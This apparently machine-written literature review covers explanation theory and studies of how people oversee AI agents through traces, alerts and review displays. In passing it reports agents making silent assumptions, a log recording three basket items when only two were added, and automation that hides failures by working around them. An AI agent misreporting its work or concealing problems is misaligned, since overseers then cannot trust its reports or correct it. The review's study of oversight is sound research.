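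The explainer may also want something the listener doesn't. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can use selective explanations to discourage people from challenging a decision. For example, a bank that wanted to avoid complaints might cite an applicant's postcode without admitting that the postcode stood in for race. Making machines explain things the way people do wouldn't prevent this, because people do it too.

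Some human habits of explanation are worth copying because they are useful, regardless of how common they are. Comparing what happened with what could have happened instead helps to identify a cause, and citing a cause the listener can control tells her what she could do differently. A designer can ask what purpose a habit serves and copy it only when the machine's explanation has the same purpose.

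The limits of human listeners matter whether or not people are good at explaining things. An explanation with thirty causes won't help users who can't follow it, however complete it is. But these limits only restrict how a designer can present the truth, and an explanation isn't good just because users find it easy to accept.

As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed treating explanations partly as arguments, which the listener can challenge. They drew on Walton's dialogues, in which the parties may have to support their claims as well as state them. A rejected applicant could then dispute both the bank's account of its decision and the decision itself. To allow this, the bank would need records that let somebody check for wrong data or a mistaken classification. If it explained the decision with an approximation, it would also have to tell the applicant which cases the approximation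 covers and why it chose those cases. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues found very little research on how explanations could help people contest decisions.

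## Do the theories support answers on request or continuous awareness?

Explanation on request suits a rejected loan applicant, because she knows that the bank turned her down and can ask why. Someone whose AI agent has made two hundred changes to her files may not know that there is anything to ask about. Whether explanation on request is enough for her depends on how she comes to ask a question.

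*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report written mainly with military teams in mind, distinguishes real-time displays of what a system is doing from later explanations of its reasons. It lists as an open question whether people should get such information continuously, in sequence or on demand. The theories of explanation were not designed to answer this question, so we have to infer what they imply.

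### Only the asker knows the foil

On contrastive accounts, the right answer depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. An agent that explains an action before anybody asks has to guess the foil or cover every possible one. Winikoff's coffee robot could leave out four of its six factors when the user named a foil, but none when she didn't. An agent that explained two hundred actions at that length would also break Grice's maxims, because the user probably wanted to know about only two or three of those actions.

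This is a good argument against explaining everything, but a weaker one for waiting until somebody asks. Buçinca and colleagues' program predicted the foil with some success. Spillner and colleagues wanted their household robot to work out which fact its owner was missing, so that she wouldn't have to ask a string of follow-up questions. Model reconciliation doesn't require a question. The hospital robot could compare its route with the nurse's model and tell her about the blocked corridor before setting off.

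Grice's maxims don't favour silence either. A colleague who knows your train is cancelled tells you without being asked. So these theories support short explanations that address a particular doubt, sometimes before the user expresses it.

### Surprise needs an expectation

Sensemaking usually starts with a surprise, which also seems to favour explanation on request. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one case, a user tells the robot to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher before the table. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. But the questionnaire described the unexpected action, so participants didn't have to notice it themselves.

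In real life, people are surprised only when they expect something and then see a fact that doesn't fit. Leila began to question her agent because she was watching it and had a guess about its next step when the birth dates disappeared. If she had gone to lunch instead, she would have come back to a neat spreadsheet and might not have noticed the dates were gone until the next race.

The data-frame theory therefore supports giving people information before they have a question, but that doesn't mean they have to watch all the time. Leila could have learned the same thing after lunch from a list of deleted columns.

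Theories of goal inference provide better support for continuous awareness. Observers infer a goal from actions as they happen, and the formula for legibility gives more weight to early actions. An early inference is valuable if the observer can still stop the agent. Otherwise, she would lose little by watching a recording later. Baker and colleagues' participants also had nothing to do but watch short animations, whereas an agent may work for hours while its user does something else.

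Malle's theory of reason explanations is neutral about timing, since an agent can state its reasons before it acts or afterwards.

### The errors nobody asks about

The central difficulty with on-demand explanation is that a person must notice something before she can ask about it. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and its user notices 30 of them unprompted. Even if she asks about all 30 and every answer is perfect, she will catch at most 30. More generally,

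errors caught = errors made × share noticed × share asked about × share exposed by the answers

If she asks about two thirds of the 30 errors she notices, and the answers expose 90 per cent of the ones she asks about, she catches 18. Perfect answers would raise this only to 20. If she noticed twice as many errors and nothing else changed, she would catch 36.

This limit has exceptions. An answer about one error may reveal another, and a careful user may ask "What did you delete?" after every job, even when she suspects nothing. But if a question is worth asking every time, the agent might as well answer it without being asked. The calculation also weights all errors equally, although the 30 she notices may include the worst.

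People don't always ask about something they have noticed. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Andrea Beretta and Salvatore Rinzivillo apply a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, who proposed that people decide whether to seek information by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding.

Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that people misjudge all three. For example, after a few weeks with an assistant, a user may skip its explanations because she believes she already knows how it works. Conversely, a user might keep asking a forecasting agent why it predicts a bad outcome because she believes that understanding the prediction will let her prevent it, when the outcome is beyond her control.

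This is a plausible account of why users don't use the explanations available to them, but Beretta and Rinzivillo did not test it. Some of the biases make users ask more and others make them ask less, so the account doesn't predict what a particular user will do. It also applies to continuous displays, because a user who sees no reason to ask for an explanation may not look at one that is always on screen.

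In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed studies mostly of older knowledge-based systems. They concluded that people want explanations when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn or lack a particular piece of knowledge, but won't use them if getting them takes too much effort. They recommended providing explanations automatically where possible without getting in the user's way.

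### "What is it doing now?"

Airline pilots had trouble noticing what their machines were doing long before language-model agents existed. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and flight simulations. When pilots described incidents, they asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

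Typically, the crew misunderstood what the automation was set to do, sometimes because it had changed mode by itself. They generally discovered this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when it flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. By then they might have very little time to recover, and an explanation would have come too late.

Woods and Sarter found that such "automation surprises" are most likely when a system acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. AI agents meet the first condition by design, and many of their users have such gaps.

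But designers shouldn't simply display more. The cockpit displays did show the current mode, but one pilot remarked that changes could slip past unless you stared at them. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguished the availability of data from its observability, meaning how much mental work it takes to extract meaning from it. A good display should help people notice things they weren't looking for. For example, the moving map of an aircraft's horizontal route lets pilots see at a glance where they are and where they are heading. An agent's trace may contain every relevant fact and still, like the mode display, make important changes easy to miss.

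Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the autopilot may correct for this until it nears its limits. The crew then has to take over suddenly and unprepared, because the flight had looked normal and they had no reason to ask anything. A human co-pilot would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting hard to control. Similarly, a software agent that works around one failure after another without reporting them may give its user no sign of trouble until it runs out of options.

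### Common ground

Human teams avoid some of these problems by keeping each other informed. Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that people in a conversation update their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, from moment to moment. A listener may not notice that the speaker has said anything, notice but not hear the words correctly, hear them but not understand, or understand. Speakers look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a relevant reply, rather than just assuming that silence means the listener has understood.

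When an agent adds a line to its trace, it usually gets no such evidence, and the user may not have noticed the line. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar problem in an army exercise. An important event appeared on a shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. Klein, Woods and colleagues wanted agents to signal their intentions because team members must be able to predict each other.

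People who share a routine can learn even from what a colleague doesn't do. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) points out that if someone would normally respond to a problem, the lack of a response suggests that the problem is absent. Users may not share such a routine with an AI agent. According to *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), little is known about how people interpret a proactive system's decision not to act.

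This theory of joint activity gives the most direct support for continuous shared awareness, but it may not apply to every use of an agent. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues define an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on each other. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and combine them at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly. A user who gives an agent a job and returns for the result may also be working in parallel with it. She is still responsible for the result, but the theory doesn't show that she needed to follow the work.

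Clark and Brennan argued that to establish common ground, people try to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose, with as little combined effort as possible. Someone whose agent is renaming holiday photographs needs to know much less than someone whose agent is making payments.

### The cost of watching

If an agent took 600 steps in an hour and its user needed five seconds to read about each, she would spend 50 minutes of that hour reading. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) thought that ChatGPT's agent mode, which showed its steps in real time, gave users too many to review, and that this burden might make them less willing to oversee the agent. Beretta and Rinzivillo likewise imagine an agent that explains its approach, alternatives and assumptions at every step, until the user is too busy reading to finish her task.

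Woods and Sarter observed that the need for monitoring and communication grows when something goes wrong, which is when people have the least attention to spare. The National Academies concluded that people generally can't absorb extensive explanations at busy moments. Some researchers cited in its report would therefore provide the information beforehand or in a later review. Others argue that real-time displays become more important when a system keeps learning, because its users' mental models go out of date.

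### Between the two

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues describe two anaesthetists who used both approaches. During a brain operation, the senior one left to check on another patient. The patient's heart rate then fell, so the junior one treated it and paged his colleague. The treatment made the heart beat too fast. When the senior anaesthetist returned, he looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat. His colleague replied that it was better than a slow one, so the senior one understood what had happened. He had not watched the whole operation, but the page alerted him, he could read the monitors at a glance, and his colleague answered his implied question.

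An agent could likewise alert its user to likely surprises. For each action, Wang and colleagues' algorithm lists the actions the user would expect next. If the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list. For example, it might explain that it is opening the dishwasher first because it can't open it while carrying the cups. Participants rated explanations that gave the key circumstances 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 1.6 for those that gave only a high-level goal.

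If alerts drew attention to 40 of the 70 errors the user had missed, the most she could catch would rise from 30 to 70. But Wang and colleagues' algorithm assumes that a user expects any action she has seen once, so it wouldn't flag a repeated mistake. It also uses only which action follows which, so if Leila's agent had just deleted an empty column, deleting a full one might not count as surprising. Klein, Woods and colleagues warned that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early and too often, or too late. Woods and Sarter suggested feedback that becomes gradually more insistent as the automation approaches its limits.

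Summaries at decision points would let users work undisturbed in between. Jang and Sundar recommend that an agent explain its plan before carrying it out, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences, so that the user can correct its interpretation of the task. If Leila's agent had stated that it was preparing the list for a website, she could have stopped it before it deleted anything. A plan can't cover everything the agent will discover later, so the agent would also need to give a summary before any step that is hard to undo.

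Another possibility is a display that shows the general state of the work and lets users ask for more detail. Following Woods and Sarter, it would highlight changes, show what should happen next and make anything abnormal easy to spot. Each item could link to the reasons for it, as Gregor and Benbasat recommended. Jang and Sundar would let users choose which explanations they see and when. This gives users more control, but they may switch off information that would have revealed an error they hadn't thought of.

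Users also need a way to act on what they see. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) treated the ability to observe a system and the ability to redirect it as equally basic requirements. Jang and Sundar described ChatGPT's agent mode as letting users pause the agent or take over the browser, but not give it new instructions while it worked.

People still need records even when alerts and displays are good. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One said that people usually don't care about transparency until it becomes relevant to them, and wanted a log showing what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked and why. Naik and colleagues suggest keeping some information always available and giving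 people a way to investigate when something goes wrong.

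## What happens when people watch an agent work?

Researchers have tested whether people work better with an agent when they can see what it is doing. In the older experiments, participants played operators of military vehicles. Newer experiments use language-model agents, whose traces are longer and whose users often have other things to do.

### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

Situation awareness is knowledge of the state of a changing environment. In Mica Endsley's theory, it has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned this into a model of what a display should tell people about an intelligent agent:

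- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects: the likely results, the chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are.

For example, the hospital robot could show the nurse that it is taking the back corridor, that builders have blocked the main one, and that it expects to reach the ward in eight minutes. The shortest explanation in model reconciliation covered only the blocked corridor.

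The levels in Endsley's theory build on each other, but Chen and colleagues thought an operator could sometimes skip one. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people rely on an agent appropriately, which includes trusting it less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. They therefore did not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. They did expect it to make the operator's job harder, because there would be more to read, but they thought that simple graphics, and having the agent calculate the chances of success, might reduce the extra work.

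*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) studied how an agent's level of transparency affected performance, trust and workload. Participants played an operator who had to complete missions by giving orders to several kinds of uncrewed vehicle.

Such experiments have had fairly encouraging results. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of displays based on the model. Transparency helped operators perform better and trust the agent to the right degree, and their own ratings suggested that it need not add to their workload. Trust rose with transparency, but showing the agent's uncertainty did not raise it further. A later review, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), also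 concluded that the model helped people and agents understand each other, though the review's lead author had helped create the model.

These experiments support continuous displays for people whose job is to supervise an agent through a screen that specialists designed for that job. Someone who asks an agent to compare ticket prices gets a long general-purpose trace instead, and she probably used the agent so that she could do something else.

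### Who watches?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its display lists the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions, next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Users can change the plan, take over the browser or type messages to the agent.

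In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping basket, and one of nine completed attempts went wrong. Another was to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and five of ten went wrong. The third was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 ended with a wrong answer.

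In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right time.

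Watching live can reveal an assumption that the user would otherwise miss, but only if she is looking in the right place when it appears. In the pizza attempt that failed, the log recorded three items as added to the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, although the browser showed that only two had been added.

The study had no group without a trace, so it can't measure how many mistakes the trace helped people catch. But having a full record on the screen did not ensure that people checked the work or acted on problems they noticed. Four participants checked the work only if something in the result looked wrong. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, thought this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

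In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily about waiting for an agent to work. Eight wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, largely because it was slow. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces impossible to follow and felt they were wasting their time. One person regularly failed to notice that a run had finished, despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, which made it harder to return to the task.

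Programmers seem to watch even less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at it only glanced. They put their effort into setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, and above all reviewing the results. When they spotted a problem during a run, correcting the agent often didn't work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

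Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely watched because they gave agents small, short tasks. If so, we can't learn much from their habits about how people should oversee an agent that works alone for hours. Twelve of the 17 also worked for the same company as the researchers. Review was difficult because developers found it hard to understand code they had not written and felt they had to review all of it again after each correction. Several assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so a good plan could make them less likely to check the work.

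### Redesigning the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three shorter displays with people reviewing a finished task. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots as evidence. The third left out most of the process and listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. A requirement might be that a search for train tickets covered the right day, and an assumption might be that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

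| Display | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly. The list of assumptions gave people something more specific to doubt. But each display came with different tasks, so some of the difference between displays may be due to the tasks. Some participants found the list confusing without the process behind it, and kept going back to the full trace.

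The final study therefore combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

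| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants were slightly more accurate with the new display because they rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more mistakes. The reported averages imply that they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

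The new display may have helped people catch mistakes faster, but the evidence is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The effect on people's confidence is also uncertain, with an interval from about 0 to 1.9. If the display does make people more confident, that is a bad sign, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it again.

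The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. A display like this can make an agent's mistake more convincing. One participant found the steps, requirements and assumptions all sensible and concluded that the results were correct. To reveal such mistakes, the ticks would have to come from a separate check of what the agent did.

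### More reasoning, or less?

Many language models also show their reasoning, which can be very long and may not reflect how they reached the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people solve problems. They gave 559 people ten reasoning problems like those on the American law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some read its full reasoning before the answer appeared, and some saw a summary of the reasoning next to the answer.

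Fernandes and colleagues found that people who saw summaries did about as well as those who saw only the answer. Pu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that long traces can make people perform worse, and that people who read them still misjudge how well they did. The experiment was much larger than the studies of agents, and it gives designers a good reason not to show the full reasoning by default. But the participants were solving self-contained problems. A user who needs to know which files an agent deleted can't get that from the answer alone.

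People also find raw reasoning unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 as harder to predict and understand than summaries of it, and as the most demanding and frustrating to read. Yet the same reasoning was the most useful for training other models. Reasoning that helps a model produce good answers may therefore be a poor explanation for its users.

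*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several formats for presenting an LLM's reasoning and found that structure helped people see where the reasoning changed direction, but did not help them agree on which steps mattered. When the researchers planted an error in one step, people using the most successful format identified that step 95.5 per cent of the time. They wrongly reported an error in only 7.7 per cent of correct traces.

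That is far better than the participants did with Magentic-UI, but planted errors are a different kind of problem from the aquarium agent's assumption about where the family lived. Every step of the agent's reasoning could have been sound and the answer still wrong for a family from Seattle. To notice this, the user has to compare the trace with facts about herself that aren't in it.

### A diagram of the finished job

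Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested another display for people who return when the work is done. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns the trace into a diagram with a box for each step and lines between steps that depend on each other. Users can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, or run the step again.

In one task, an agent had to save a list of books to one sheet of a spreadsheet, the fiction to a second and the non-fiction to a third. Its instructions left out the third sheet. The diagram showed two branches leading to sheets instead of three, and one participant identified the mistake from the missing branch. The step would also be missing from an ordinary trace, but a gap is probably easier to see in a diagram than in a long list.

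Twenty regular users of agents took part. In all 46 sessions they could see the chat with the agent, a list of its progress and the results. In half of the sessions they also had the diagram. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 65 per cent of sessions with the diagram and 30 per cent without it. With the diagram they also recalled more of the agent's main steps (94 per cent against 78) and answered more questions about the process correctly (82 per cent against 57).

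The diagram seemed to help more with some mistakes than with others, although only five or six people judged each task in each condition. When the instructions had swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles, five of six people noticed with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. When the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as being in Europe, a misunderstanding that a diagram of the steps can't show, three of six noticed with the diagram and two of six without it.

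Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the results were right in one of ten sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the agent had done the job. People who compared sources, such as the instructions and the results, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Even without the diagram, they were right in six of ten. But participants chose their own method, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with.

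A more serious limitation of the experiment is that every task participants judged contained a mistake, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The diagram clearly improved people's understanding of the process, but we can't tell from the results whether it also made them reject good work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided this problem by including correct answers.

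### Company during the wait

Displays for reviewing an agent's work afterward can't help a user stop the agent before it finishes. Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar for people waiting while an agent works. It is a second chat beside the main one, run by a separate model that reads the agent's trace and its work so far. Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, along with ideas she might want to explore. She can ask Sidecar questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

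This applies the idea of giving people a few relevant facts before they ask. If somebody asks for a web page to plan a shared meal, for example, Sidecar might show that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes the guests need. The user can ignore this, ask about it, or prepare a new instruction.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built simple web tools, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had Sidecar, compared with 35 per cent when they didn't. With Sidecar, they also felt less distracted, more involved in what the AI was doing, and more able to make progress while they waited.

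Six participants discovered decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building and was able to intervene. With the ordinary display, this participant had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen. Another pointed out that an early warning could save money, because the user could stop a run that was going wrong.

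The drawback was that the median rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. People didn't mind thinking about the task itself, but it took effort to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions were about something several steps ahead. The right level of detail also varied from person to person. A designer without a coding background had no use for Sidecar's comments on an algorithm, and would have preferred to know why the agent had chosen a font.

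Sidecar gave people extra things to think about during time they would otherwise have spent waiting or doing something else. We would expect more demand if they were paying more attention to the task. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier experiments with vehicle operators, which suggested that transparency need not increase workload.

The study doesn't show that this attention led to better work. Pu and colleagues measured what people did and how they felt, but not how many of the agent's mistakes they caught or how good the finished videos and tools were. Some participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they could have missed a mistake that didn't appear in Sidecar. Five participants gave Sidecar's novelty as a reason for their interest, which might fade after a few weeks. Sidecar also combined a chat with suggestions, so the study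 can't show which of the two was responsible for the results.

### Live, afterwards or on request

Sidecar offers some evidence about questions. Fourteen of the 16 participants typed in its chat at least once, and those building web tools mostly used it to clarify the agent's decisions or plan what to do next. One saw in the list how the agent was processing audio and asked why it had chosen that method. The display gave this user something to ask about, which an agent that only waits for questions cannot do. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' opening study, only two of the 12 participants used the chat to check the agent's work, although the tasks and systems were too different for a direct comparison.

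None of these studies compared watching live, reviewing afterwards and asking questions as ways to find the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues' participants got better results, but that doesn't prove review works better than watching, because the diagram, the tasks and the kinds of mistake also differed from those in the other studies.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only at the end. Wu and colleagues, discussing the same research, point out that frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, but waiting until the end lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to repair.

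People may still make the wrong decision even when asked at the right time. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some had a model review them, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer of the actions that overstepped the agent's limits than either other method did. But a person had explicitly approved most of these actions as they came up.

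Salerno and colleagues' own study, with 18 interviews and 115 survey responses from software practitioners, suggests why approval may mean so little. People understood an agent mainly through what they could see, such as changed files, logs and reasoning text, and were less sure what it did with their data or out of their view. How closely they checked depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. The researchers warn that someone who keeps approving an action may just be tired of being asked. They recommend that an approval request make clear what the action would do and whether the user could undo it.
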